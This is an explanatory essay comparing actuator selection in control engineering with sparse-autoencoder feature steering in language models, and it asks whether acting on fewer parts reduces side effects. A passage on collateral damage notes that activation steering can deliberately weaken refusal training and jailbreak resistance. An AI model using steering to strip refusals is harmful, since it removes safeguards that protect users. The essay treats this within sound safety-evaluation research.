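# Sparse actuator selection in control engineering and sparse feature steering in language models: does acting on fewer parts do less collateral damage?

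## What does it mean to steer a system, and what counts as collateral damage?

Control engineers apply inputs to a system, such as an aircraft, a power grid or the heating of an office block, to make it behave as its operator wants. Each device that acts on the system costs money, uses power and needs maintenance, so engineers have long looked for ways to run large systems with few devices. Researchers who work on language models now face a problem that looks similar. In activation steering, they change a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it, by altering the numbers that pass between its layers. Some of them hope that altering only a few well-chosen internal features will shift one behaviour, such as how readily the model refuses a request, without affecting its arithmetic, general knowledge or prose.

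The hope that acting on fewer parts does less collateral damage conflates acting in few places, acting weakly, and having few side effects. A small heating problem shows how they differ.

### A building with one heater

Take three rooms in a row and write down how many degrees each one is above the temperature outdoors. These three numbers are the state of the system, x. Suppose that over an hour each room keeps 80% of its warmth and gains 10% of each neighbour's. Linear control theory describes the whole arrangement in one line:

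x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

A is the table of those percentages, u(t) (the input) lists what the heaters put out in hour t, and B records which rooms each heater warms. Each heater is an actuator with its own column in B, so selecting actuators from a given stock means selecting columns of B. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, starts from the same equation.

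A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. This is true if the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on, with as many terms as there are state variables, together span every dimension of the state. B gives the immediate effect of an input, and AB gives its effect an hour later. With a single heater in the first room, the columns are (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.1, 0) and (0.65, 0.16, 0.01), which span all three dimensions. One heater can therefore set all three temperatures, provided it can also cool. A heater in the middle room cannot, because it always warms both end rooms equally.

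Now suppose the building starts at the outdoor temperature, and the operator wants the third room to be one degree warmer after three hours, with the other two back where they began. A heater in the third room can do this with one unit of heat in the last hour. The heater in the first room can do it too, but only with inputs of 100, −160 and 63, which swing the first room to 100 degrees above the outdoor temperature and then to 80 below it. Control energy, the sum of the squared inputs, is 1 for the third room's heater and 39,569 for the first room's. Both plans use one actuator, so we learn very little from the number of actuators about how much control energy a plan needs or how much it disturbs the rooms along the way. Control engineers have a body of methods for finding the heater that needs less control energy.

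### Steering a language model with a dense vector

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as a direct path from the model's input to its output. We write h for its value at one layer and one token. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 layers, and its h has 4,096 entries.

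The simplest way to steer is to add a fixed vector v to h, scaled by a strength α:

h' = h + αv

The later layers then carry on from h' as if nothing had happened. The difficulty lies in finding a v that stands for the wanted behaviour, and the usual answer is to contrast examples. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, follows a recipe named contrastive activation addition. Each example is a prompt with two opposed answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Raj records h at the answer in both cases, subtracts, and averages over all N examples:

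v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, N was 900. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, uses a looser version that needs no pairs. It takes the average of h over text that expresses a concept and subtracts the average over text that does not. In both versions, averaging cancels much of what the examples do not share. The subtraction does not drive any of the 4,096 entries to zero, so the vector counts as dense.

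α is hard to interpret by itself because the typical length of h varies by layer and model. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added push divided by the average length of h at that layer. This ratio is the closest thing to a common unit of steering strength.

### Steering with a latent feature

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, separately trained network that rewrites h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has two halves:

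z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a list z of feature values, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each column of W_dec by its feature value and adds the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. The column d_f for feature f is called its decoder direction. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for each nonzero feature. The dictionaries are large. For Llama 3.1 8B, Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, used one with roughly 32,000 features and another with 128,000. People or other language models later give each feature a label, such as "baseball", based on the text that activates it. These labels can be wrong, and Jørgensen and Hansen add that the dictionary is not guaranteed to be complete.

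There are two common ways to steer with a feature. The first is clamping, which fixes the feature's value at some number c. Jørgensen and Hansen run the encoder, compute the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ, overwrite the value z_f with c, run the decoder, and add e back before passing the result on. Adding e back matters because the dictionary never reproduces h exactly. Passing on the bare reconstruction would alter the model even if no feature had changed, and an experimenter could mistake the resulting damage for an effect of the feature.

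The second way skips the encoder and simply adds the decoder direction, h' = h + αd_f. Wu and colleagues steer like this in their main comparison, and so does Duan. The two methods are closer than they look. With the error kept, everything in clamping cancels except the one changed term, which leaves

h' = h + (c − z_f) d_f

Both methods therefore push along the same direction and differ only in the coefficient. Adding pushes by the same amount everywhere, whereas clamping pushes by c minus the feature's current activation. If c is within the feature's natural range, clamping strengthens the feature where it was weak and weakens it where it was strong. Duan chose addition to avoid these changes of sign. Clamping at zero switches a feature off. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) switches off a whole set of features by subtracting their decoder contributions from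 the original stream.

### How far the two fields match

The parallel with the heated building is now easy to draw.

| Control engineering | Language model |
|---|---|
| state x | activations h at one layer |
| one time step | one layer |
| matrix A | the next layer's effect on a small change in h |
| one actuator, a column of B | one feature's decoder direction |
| input u | changes in feature values |

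If u lists the changes in feature values at some layer, the residual stream there changes by W_dec u, and the resulting change at the next layer, δh, is approximately A W_dec u. Steering one feature means u has a single nonzero entry.

Several papers apply control theory directly to steering, although mostly without SAEs. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) treats common steering methods as proportional controllers, which push in proportion to the remaining error. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) uses each layer's matrix of derivatives as A and the identity matrix as B, so its controller can push on every coordinate at every layer. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) comes closer to a single actuator, allowing one concept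 direction per layer and one number for how hard to push along it. On GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, its linear approximation with only 32 state variables predicted which layers were most sensitive to a push, with rank correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 on every task shown.

So the linear approximation works better than one might expect for a network built from nonlinear parts, but it is still local. Nettasinghe and Joseph fit their matrices separately for each prompt, hold all tokens but the last fixed, and test small pushes. Practical steering often pushes at every token, hard enough to change what the model writes, and the new words then become part of the model's input.

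The two cases differ in other ways too, most importantly in cost. An engineer wants few heaters because heaters are expensive. Once someone has trained a dictionary of 32,000 directions, using fifty of them takes hardly more computation than using one. The engineer's main reason for sparsity therefore doesn't apply, so some other benefit, such as less collateral damage, has to justify it. The directions also overlap, unlike separate devices with known wiring, because there are eight or more of them for every dimension of the stream. A push along one will usually register on others. With so many directions to choose from, a given h is usually reachable, but nobody knows which h corresponds to "refuses a little more often and is otherwise the same".

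### Four senses of "sparse"

Both literatures use the word "sparse" in several senses. An intervention can be sparse in the dictionary, meaning that it changes few latent features, or sparse in coordinates, meaning that most of the 4,096 entries of the added vector are zero. The first does not imply the second. SAE training penalizes nonzero feature values but not nonzero entries in a decoder direction, so changing a single feature generally changes every coordinate of the residual stream.

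An intervention can also touch few layers or components. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, counts pairs of a direction and a site, where a site is a particular layer, component and token position. Finally, an intervention can act at few moments. Control engineers distinguish s-sparse control, which caps how many inputs may be active at any instant, from maximum hands-off control, which keeps the inputs at zero for as much of the time as possible. When a language model writes text, the natural moments are tokens. Duan pushes only at the last token of each context, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen clamp at every token.

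A typical feature-steering experiment is thus sparse in the dictionary and in layers, but dense in coordinates and often dense in time. A difference-of-means vector added at one layer is just as sparse in layers. When someone reports that sparse steering did less harm than dense steering, it helps to know in which of these senses the two differed.

### What counts as damage

The models discussed here are aligned only in the sense that their developers have trained them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They may or may not have good values. According to *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), refusal training is the main source of safety in such models, and it suppresses unsafe abilities without erasing them. Someone can therefore steer refusal deliberately, or damage it unintentionally while steering something else.

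Collateral damage is any change from steering other than the intended one. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into changes in language quality, task capabilities, and safety and reliability. Language quality covers fluency. Task capabilities cover language understanding, knowledge (tested with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions), mathematics, and whether the answer still addresses the instruction. Safety and reliability cover resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round refusals), needless refusals, social bias and truthfulness. Many other studies add GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, to the capability tests.

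Benchmarks like these miss changes in a model's manner, which are very common. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models toward about fifty behaviours each and had another model score the output on 67 behaviours. In 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, steering one behaviour changed the score on the other, which amounts to some 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median side effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects do not come simply from disturbing the model. Some effects changed sign depending on which behaviour in the pair was steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. All the steering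 used dense difference-of-means vectors, so the results do not show whether sparse steering reduces these side effects, as it is supposed to.

It is also possible to define damage inside the model, before any text appears. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from the directions f that stand for features other than the target. If steering moves the activations from h to h', the unwanted change along f is fᵀ(h' − h), and the damage is the average of its square over all such directions:

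E[(fᵀ(h' − h))²] = (h' − h)ᵀ Σ (h' − h)

The matrix Σ describes how the directions of the non-target features are spread out. If they were spread evenly, the formula would reduce to a constant times the squared length of the push, and damage would depend only on that length. Real features cluster, so two pushes of equal length can do very different amounts of damage. The formula does not include the number of features adjusted to produce h' − h, so if it is the right measure, sparsity can help only by changing the direction or length of the push. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the measure closely tracked lost accuracy, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on six benchmarks. However, both quantities presumably grow as steering gets stronger, so the close fit is weaker evidence for the measure than it first appears.

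### Comparing at equal effect

Suppose that steering one feature raises a model's refusal of harmful requests from 60% to 65% and leaves its MMLU score unchanged, while a dense vector raises refusal to 95% and lowers the score by four points. These results don't show that the feature is the cleaner tool, because the dense vector might also have left the score unchanged if the experimenter had turned it down until refusal reached 65%. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) warns against this inference, because a weak intervention preserves the model's abilities by hardly changing the model.

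Researchers can compare two methods fairly by varying the strength of both, finding settings at which they change the target behaviour by the same amount, and comparing the side effects there. This equal-effect comparison requires testing each method at more than one strength. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), a study of feature steering that found severe losses, tested only one strength and acknowledges that a lower one might have caused smaller losses. Yang and colleagues plot the whole curve of side effects against target effect for each method whose strength they can adjust. Raj instead fixes the accuracy loss a user will accept at one, three or five percentage points and looks for the largest change in behaviour within that limit.

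Two popular shortcuts are less safe. Duan divides the number of disturbed features by the size of the change in the model's output scores. This is a sensible way to rank features pushed equally hard, but using it instead of matching would assume that damage grows in proportion to effect. If damage grows faster than that at high strengths, the ratio still favors the weaker push. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of scores for concept, instruction-following and fluency, which is useful for choosing a strength but mixes the wanted effect with the damage. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also objects that strength sweeps scored this way measure a trade-off with capability and never test whether unrelated concepts moved.

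Besides matching methods by effect, Luo and colleagues match them by the size of the push, which shows how much each method changes behaviour per unit of disturbance. They point out that this comparison can mislead if one method acts at a single layer and the other spreads the same total over all of them, so they add dense baselines confined to the SAE's layer, and to the directions available to the SAE. Measuring the target behaviour also needs care, because strong steering can make a model produce gibberish, which an automated judge may label as unsafe. Luo and colleagues therefore count an answer as harmful only if it is also coherent.

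Zhang's formulation sets separate limits on how far the behaviour may fall short of its target, the change on unrelated prompts, the energy of the push, and the number of sites and directions used. A plan can meet any one of these limits and break the others, as the badly placed heater did.

An experiment could settle the question by steering one target behaviour in one aligned model with a few latent features and, separately, with a dense vector. Both would act at the same layer and on the same tokens, with their strengths adjusted until they change the target behaviour equally. If the few features cause smaller losses in utility, text quality and other behaviours, over a range of effect sizes and on several models, then sparsity reduces collateral damage. If the difference disappears once the effects match, the apparent advantage came from weaker steering. The few features may also be unable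 to change the behaviour as much as the dense vector does while keeping the text readable, in which case the two methods can't be compared at those larger effect sizes.

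## How do control engineers choose a small set of actuators?

Engineers turn "use few actuators" into different mathematical problems depending on what they want to save. Some look for the smallest number of devices that makes a system controllable. Others fix the number of devices and look for the set that needs the least energy. Still others balance the number of devices against running costs, or keep every device and limit how often each one acts. Some of these problems are much harder to solve than others, and the order of difficulty is unintuitive.

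### The fewest states to actuate

The heater in the middle room cannot control the three-room building because it does not affect the difference between the end rooms' temperatures, which shrinks by 20% an hour.

Every linear system has quantities that evolve separately like this. A left eigenvector of A is a vector v for which vᵀA = λvᵀ, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying the system's equation by vᵀ gives

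vᵀx(t+1) = λvᵀx(t) + vᵀBu(t)

The weighted sum vᵀx therefore follows its own equation, which the inputs enter only through vᵀB. If vᵀB is zero, no input can affect that sum, and the system is not controllable. For the building, v = (1, 0, −1) and λ = 0.8, and the middle heater's column (0, 1, 0) gives vᵀB = 0. The Popov–Belevitch–Hautus test adds that the system is controllable if vᵀB is nonzero for every left eigenvector.

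Olshevsky (2013) used this test in *Minimal Controllability Problems* to study how few state variables need an input. Suppose A has distinct eigenvalues, so it has one left eigenvector per state variable, up to scaling. An input on state i can affect vᵀx only if the i-th entry of the left eigenvector v is nonzero. The engineer therefore needs a set of states that includes at least one nonzero position from every left eigenvector. Computer scientists call this a hitting set problem.

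Take a system of four states with left eigenvectors v₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0), v₃ = (0, 0, 1, 1) and v₄ = (0, 0, 0, 1).

| Actuated state | Eigenvectors it hits |
|---|---|
| 1 | v₁ |
| 2 | v₁, v₂ |
| 3 | v₂, v₃ |
| 4 | v₃, v₄ |

States 2 and 4 together hit all four, so two actuators are enough. A single actuator would have to act on state 4, the only state that hits v₄, but state 4 misses v₁.

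With four states we can check every combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each added state. Olshevsky's greedy algorithm instead adds one state at a time, choosing whichever hits the most remaining eigenvectors. He measures this by the rank of the matrix with columns B, AB, A²B and so on, which, if the eigenvalues are distinct, equals the number of eigenvectors hit. In the example, states 2, 3 and 4 each hit two eigenvectors, so they tie at the first step. If the algorithm picks state 3, then v₁ and v₄ remain, and no single state hits both, so it ends up with three actuators, one more than necessary.

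The size of the best possible set limits how many actuators the greedy method can use. If the best set has k states, together they hit every eigenvector, so at each step at least one of them hits at least 1/k of the eigenvectors that remain. The greedy choice hits at least as many, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the eigenvectors it started with, and none remain after about k log n steps. For n = 4 and k = 2, the limit is three actuators, which is the number the unlucky run uses. For n = 100 and k = 3, it is 14.

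Olshevsky also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor better than the greedy algorithm's by more than a constant factor. He showed how to encode any hitting set problem in a matrix A = V⁻¹DV. The rows of V represent the sets, with diagonal entries large enough to make V invertible, and D is a diagonal matrix with eigenvalues 1, 2, …, n. A polynomial-time algorithm for choosing actuators would therefore also solve hitting set problems, which are NP-hard even to approximate within a factor of c log n for some constant c.

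These are worst cases. In Olshevsky's simulations on 10,000 random networks of up to 100 nodes, the greedy algorithm found a single state from which to control the whole network in 9,990 cases and needed two states in the other 10. He had excluded networks with nearly equal eigenvalues. On networks of as few as 20 nodes, the standard numerical test of controllability often gave meaningless results because the matrix it uses was so close to singular. Such systems, like the building with a heater only in the first room, can need enormous inputs.

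This formulation minimises the number of places where an engineer has to attach something. Ballotta and colleagues describe two variants that are closer to practice. Pequito and colleagues (2017) allow for broken devices. To survive s failures, a design must hit every eigenvector s + 1 times. In the example, protection against one failure would require two separate devices on state 4, the only state that hits v₄. Ballotta and Joseph (2026) start from a fixed list of actuators, each of which may act on many states at once, and look for the fewest that suffice. A dictionary of decoder directions is a list of this kind. But those directions are dense, so almost any of them would have some effect on almost every eigenvector of a linear approximation. A test for controllability would therefore hardly distinguish one feature from another.

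### The best k actuators from a list

More often, an engineer already knows how many devices the budget allows and wants the best set of that size. "Best" usually refers to the controllability Gramian. For a set S of actuators and a horizon of T steps, it is

W(S) = Σ Aⁱbⱼbⱼᵀ(Aᵀ)ⁱ

where bⱼ is the column of actuator j, and the sum runs over the actuators in S and over i from 0 to T − 1. The least energy that takes the system from rest to a state x is xᵀW⁻¹x. Each actuator adds its own term to W, so adding a device never raises the energy needed.

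Engineers have several ways to summarize the energy needed for all possible targets in a single number. The trace of W⁻¹ adds up the energy needed to change each state variable by one unit while leaving the rest at zero. The inverse of W's smallest eigenvalue is the energy needed for the hardest target of length one. The determinant of W reflects the volume of the set of states reachable with at most one unit of energy, which is proportional to √det W. The values for the three-room building over a three-hour horizon are as follows.

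| Heaters in rooms | Trace of W⁻¹ | √det W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,734 | 0.001 |
| 2 | infinite | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 53.9 | 0.29 |
| 1 and 3 | 27.7 | 0.40 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 2.98 |

With only two heaters, the end rooms are the best places by both measures. Larger systems have too many combinations to list, so engineers again use greedy selection. Suppose the measure has diminishing returns, or is submodular, meaning that adding an actuator to a set never raises the score more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the first. If the measure is also zero for the empty set and never decreases when an actuator is added, greedy selection of k actuators achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

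The logarithm of det W has diminishing returns, but it is minus infinity for any set that leaves the system uncontrollable, so a greedy algorithm could not rank such sets at the start. In *Minimal Actuator Placement with Bounds on Control Effort*, Tzoumas, Rahimian and colleagues (2014) add a small constant ε to the diagonal, in effect scoring each set by log det(W + εI), and prove that this measure still has diminishing returns. They also treat the reverse problem of finding the fewest actuators that meet a given energy bound. For a range of problem parameters, greedy selection comes within a factor of order log n of the optimum. If the energy bound is loose enough, the problem becomes the same as Olshevsky's.

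The guarantee does not apply to the smallest eigenvalue of W, because an actuator can raise it more when another is already in place. Suppose one actuator reaches only the first of two state variables, and another reaches only the second. Either one alone leaves the smallest eigenvalue at zero, but the two together raise it above zero. Zare, Mohammadi and colleagues (2018), in *Proximal algorithms for large-scale statistical modeling and sensor/actuator selection*, point to several other control objectives that lack diminishing returns.

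Even when the guarantee holds, the chosen heaters can need much more energy than another set of the same size, because the guarantee applies to a logarithm, and large differences in energy can be small on a logarithmic scale. On the building with ε = 0.001, the greedy algorithm picks the middle heater first, because that heater alone reaches two dimensions easily, and it ends with rooms 1 and 2. This pair's score, counted from the empty set, is over 96% of the best score, but by the trace measure the pair needs almost twice the energy of the pair in the end rooms. With ε = 0.00001, the algorithm starts in an end room and finds the better pair.

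### Letting a penalty remove actuators

So far the engineer chooses the devices first and works out the inputs later. Sparsity-promoting control does both at once. It applies to feedback control, in which the inputs respond continually to the state through a matrix of gains K:

u = −Kx

Row i of K determines what actuator i does. If the whole row is zero, the actuator does nothing, so the engineer can leave it out.

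Zare and colleagues consider a system that random disturbances keep knocking off balance, dx/dt = Ax + Bu + d. The usual aim is to minimise the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. Q sets the price of letting the state stray, and R the price of input. The best K for this problem generally uses every actuator. To drop some, they add a penalty on the length of each row:

minimise trace(QX + KᵀRKX) + γ Σ wᵢ‖Kᵢ‖

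Here X is the covariance of the state, the long-run average of xxᵀ, so the trace is the average cost from before. Kᵢ is row i of K, the wᵢ are weights, and γ sets how much the engineer cares about using few devices. X and K also have to agree with the dynamics:

(A − BK)X + X(A − BK)ᵀ + V = 0

where V is the covariance of the disturbances.

The penalty uses lengths rather than squared lengths because penalizing lengths can make rows exactly zero. At each step of the computation, it shortens every row by a fixed amount, and any row shorter than that amount becomes zero. A squared penalty shrinks each row in proportion to its size, so the row never quite reaches zero.

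In this form the problem is hard, because K and X multiply each other and an algorithm may get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The remedy is to optimise over Y = KX instead of K. The cost becomes

trace(QX + YᵀRYX⁻¹) + γ Σ wᵢ‖Yᵢ‖

and the constraint becomes linear:

AX + XAᵀ − BY − YᵀBᵀ + V = 0

This problem is convex, so any local minimum is a global one. Its solution gives the gains as K = YX⁻¹. Since X is invertible, a row of Y is zero exactly when the same row of K is zero, so setting a row of Y to zero still removes an actuator. The two penalties weigh the remaining rows differently, so the convex problem is closely related to the original but not equivalent to it.

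A penalty on length also penalizes heavily used actuators more than lightly used ones. Zare and colleagues correct for this by solving the problem repeatedly and resetting each weight to wᵢ = 1/(‖Yᵢ‖ + ε), with a small ε. The term wᵢ‖Yᵢ‖ is then close to one for any row clearly in use, whatever its size, and zero for an empty row, so the total penalty approximates the number of active actuators. Once the set stops changing, they remove the penalty and compute the best gains for the remaining actuators.

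Their test case is the Swift–Hohenberg equation, a model of how patterns form in fluids, with 64 grid points and one possible actuator at each. As γ grows, the number of actuators falls and the average cost rises. With 30 actuators, the cost was 20% higher than with all 64. A greedy method that deleted actuators one by one did somewhat worse, with a 24.6% increase for the same number. They also tried the obvious shortcut of computing the dense controller and keeping the actuators with the largest rows. This selected a different set from the optimisation, so an actuator's importance in the dense controller is evidently a poor guide to its importance when most of the others have been removed.

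These figures come from one system and one choice of Q and R, so there is no reason to expect 20% elsewhere. But they show the typical trade-off, in which the engineer accepts a known loss of performance in order to use fewer actuators.

An earlier version of the method removed communication links instead of whole actuators. *Design of Optimal Sparse Feedback Gains via the Alternating Direction Method* (Lin, Fardad and Jovanović, 2011) penalised the individual entries of the gain matrix. A nonzero entry in row i and column j means that actuator i needs a measurement of state j, so each zero removes a link. All the actuators may stay in use, each with fewer measurements. Lin and colleagues start from the dense controller and gradually raise the penalty weight γ, following the solution as links disappear. Their objective function is not convex in general, so they rely on numerical experience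 and cannot guarantee the best solution. According to *Data-driven sparse sensor placement based on A-optimal design of experiment with ADMM* (2020), Dhingra, Jovanović and Luo later extended this framework to the choice of sensors and actuators.

### Acting rarely, or through a few inputs at a time

An engineer can also install every actuator and limit how long they run. Maximum hands-off control keeps the input at zero for as much of the time as possible while still reaching the target by a deadline and staying within a limit on the input's strength. This saves fuel, reduces wear and lets equipment idle.

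The time spent acting is hard to minimise directly, because the penalty jumps from zero to one as soon as the input is nonzero. Engineers usually minimise the total absolute input instead, a classical problem known as fuel-optimal control. Ballotta and colleagues explain that Nagahara and colleagues proved in 2016 that the two problems have the same solutions if A is invertible and each actuator could control the system by itself. Nagahara and colleagues also showed that the input in these solutions is either off or at full strength in one direction or the other.

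Suppose a room is one degree too warm and its excess temperature x, which decays by itself, follows dx/dt = −x + u, with time in hours. The air conditioner can supply any u between −1 and 1, and the operator wants x to be exactly zero after two hours. Because the effect of early cooling partly fades before the deadline, the hands-off solution, which acts for the least time, waits for 1 hour and 51 minutes and then cools at full power for the last 9 minutes. The solution with the least control energy cools throughout and never exceeds 28% of full power. Its energy is 0.037, compared with 0.145 for the hands-off solution. Acting for only 7% of the time therefore takes about four times the energy and more than three times the peak power, so the aims of acting rarely and acting weakly conflict in this example.

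In s-sparse control, at most s inputs can be active at each time step, but the choice of inputs can change from step to step. Its main application is in networks with limited bandwidth, where a controller can send commands to only a few devices at once. Joseph and Murthy proved in 2021 that a controllable system remains controllable under this limit if s is at least one and at least n − rank(A).

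The second condition comes from the last step, x(K) = Ax(K−1) + Bu(K−1). The term Ax(K−1) can only produce states in the range of A, which has rank(A) dimensions. The final input has to supply the other n − rank(A) dimensions, so it needs at least that many active actuators. In the three-room building, A is invertible, so with a heater in every room the building remains controllable even if only one heater may run in any hour.

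Using fewer actuators at each step means taking more steps to reach a target. In a system with 100 state variables and 20 independent actuators, an engineer who can use all 20 at every step can guarantee reaching any target in 5 to 81 steps, depending on the system. Using them one at a time raises this to 100 steps.

If energy matters as well, the engineer has to choose a schedule, that is, which actuators to switch on at which step. Siami and colleagues (2021) allow an average of d active actuators per step over T steps. Their algorithm finds a schedule, with suitably rescaled inputs, whose Gramian matches that of the full set in every direction to within a fraction

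ε = 2 / (√(dT/n) + √(n/(dT)))

This formula does not depend on the number of available actuators. With T = n and an average of 16 active actuators, ε is 0.47 whether the system has 50 actuators or 5,000. The guarantee relies on the budget being an average. Under a strict limit at every step, greedy selection can fill a time step with the actuators that look best at that point, after which no later choice can make the system controllable. Ballotta and colleagues also note that methods for computing sparse inputs directly tend to neglect energy, and they list handling sparsity and effort together as an open problem.

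### Reaching one target with the fewest actuators

Engineers often don't need full controllability. Moving a system from one particular state to another may take far fewer actuators. *Minimal Reachability is Hard To Approximate* (Jadbabaie, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with n state variables. The first variable changes at a rate equal to the sum of all the others, and the others stay constant unless something pushes them. One actuator on the first variable is enough to move it from 0 to 1 and leave the rest at 0. Full control requires an actuator on each of the other n − 1 variables, because nothing else can change them.

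Minimal reachability is a smaller task than minimal controllability, but it is harder to approximate. Both problems are NP-hard, and *Minimal Reachability Problems* (2015) linked the hardness of reachability to hitting sets. For controllability, a greedy algorithm comes within a factor of order log n of the minimum number of actuators. For reachability, Jadbabaie and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of 2 to a power of order (log n)^(1−δ), for any δ above zero. By comparison, putting an actuator on every state uses at most n times the minimum, and n is 2 to the power log n. The result holds even if the final state may miss the target by a certain error.

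The two problems differ in how an algorithm can measure its progress. In the controllability problem, each newly hit eigenvector is a permanent gain. In the reachability problem, a system starting from rest can reach the target exactly when the target is in the span of the available columns, and a column may appear useless until another is added. Earlier guarantees for greedy algorithms relied on a published lemma that adding columns reduces the squared distance from the target to the span with diminishing returns. Jadbabaie and colleagues refuted it with three columns, (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the target (−1, 1, 1). With only the first column, the squared distance is 3, and adding the third leaves it at 3 because the target is at right angles to both. With the first two columns, the squared distance is 1, and adding the third reduces it to 0.

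The proof of the general result uses systems that contain variable selection, a known hard problem from statistics. The problem is to find the fewest columns of a matrix U that combine to give a vector z, or something close to it. Actuating a state in such a system makes one column of U available, but it also lets the engineer push on that state directly, which could bypass the problem. The systems therefore contain many copies of U stacked on top of each other, enough that a few direct pushes can't make a difference.

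This result is more directly relevant to language models than the others are. For a single layer with no dynamics, finding the fewest latent features whose decoder directions add up to a dense steering vector is variable selection, with the SAE's decoder matrix as U. The theorem concerns the worst possible matrices, and the problem may be much easier for a trained dictionary. Still, if a greedy search needs 50 features to reproduce a vector, that does not rule out a set of five that would also work.

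### Where side effects come in

Ballotta and colleagues mention medicine as one reason for sparse control, because treatments that act on a few selected targets help limit side effects. The corresponding mathematical condition requires only that u have at most s nonzero entries, and it includes no term for side effects.

Most of these formulations also do not penalize how far the state moves along the way. Controllability tests check only whether the inputs can drive the system to any chosen state, and Gramian measures quantify the input energy. A target state constrains every variable, including those the engineer would like to leave alone, but only at the final moment. The quadratic cost is the exception, because its xᵀQx term penalizes movement of the state at any time. But the engineer chooses Q, and a variable with zero weight can drift without penalty unless it affects one that has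 weight.

A last pair of heaters shows how this choice can change which actuator is selected. The operator wants to warm the third room by one degree within the hour, using one heater. A small heater warms only that room, by one degree per unit of input. A large one, in the wall between the second and third rooms, warms both by two degrees per unit. The small heater needs an input of 1, so its energy, the square of the input, is 1. The large heater needs an input of only 0.5, so its energy is 0.25, but it also warms the second room by one degree. If the operator minimizes energy alone, the large heater is better. If the operator also adds q times the squared temperature change in the second room, the total is 0.25 + q for the large heater and still 1 for the small one, so the small heater is better once q exceeds 0.75. Both plans use one actuator, but the one with the smaller input has the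 larger side effect.

Nguyen and colleagues proposed a quadratic cost of the same kind to measure damage in language models, with their matrix Σ in place of Q.

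## Does using fewer actuators keep a control action local?

Using fewer actuators can make a control action less local. Suppose the operator of the three-room building wants to keep the third room one degree above the outdoor temperature and the other two at the outdoor temperature. The third room's heater directly warms only that room, and 0.13 units of heat per hour are enough to hold it there. But heat leaks into the rest of the building, and once the temperatures settle, the second room is 0.67 degrees too warm and the first is 0.33 degrees too warm. To prevent this, the operator needs another device that removes 0.1 units of heat from the second room every hour, while the third room's heater supplies 0.2.

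Motter (2015) points out in *Networkcontrology* that a few actuators may be able to bring a system to a given state, but keeping it there usually requires manipulating most of its variables, unless the state is already stable. So control theory doesn't support the general claim that sparse action is local. It is local in some systems, but only those with particular properties, and controlling the whole of such a system usually takes many actuators.

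### What few actuators cost in energy

A large control input can disturb the parts of a system it passes through on its way to the target, although high control energy is not damage in itself. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, give an example in which nodes are arranged in a line. At each step, every node passes half its value to the next node and keeps nothing, and the only actuator acts on the first node. To raise the tenth node by one unit, the actuator has to add 512 units to the first, and the nodes in between rise by 256, 128 and so on as the pulse passes. The energy is 512², or 262,144, and each extra node between the actuator and the target multiplies it by four.

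Pasqualetti and colleagues also prove a bound for any stable network whose connections are equally strong in both directions. If λ is the size of A's largest eigenvalue and the engineer drives k of the n nodes, the hardest target of length one needs an energy of at least

(1 − λ²) / λ^(2(⌈n/k⌉ − 1))

where ⌈n/k⌉ is n/k rounded up. For 100 nodes and λ = 0.5, this comes to about 3 × 10⁵⁹ with one actuator, 196,608 with ten, 48 with 25 and 3 with 50. What matters is the ratio of nodes to actuators, so an engineer with a fixed energy budget needs a number of actuators that grows in proportion to the network.

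Some networks are exceptions. Ballotta and colleagues describe a 2015 result by Bianchin and colleagues, who showed that a single actuator can control a ring of any size with bounded energy if the connections are suitably asymmetric. In the chain, for example, if each node doubles what it passes on, one unit of energy is enough to reach any state of length one, however long the chain is. But control actions in this system do not stay local. If the operator raises the first node by one unit and then stops, the tenth node is at 512 nine steps later, and no further input at the first node can catch up with the pulse.

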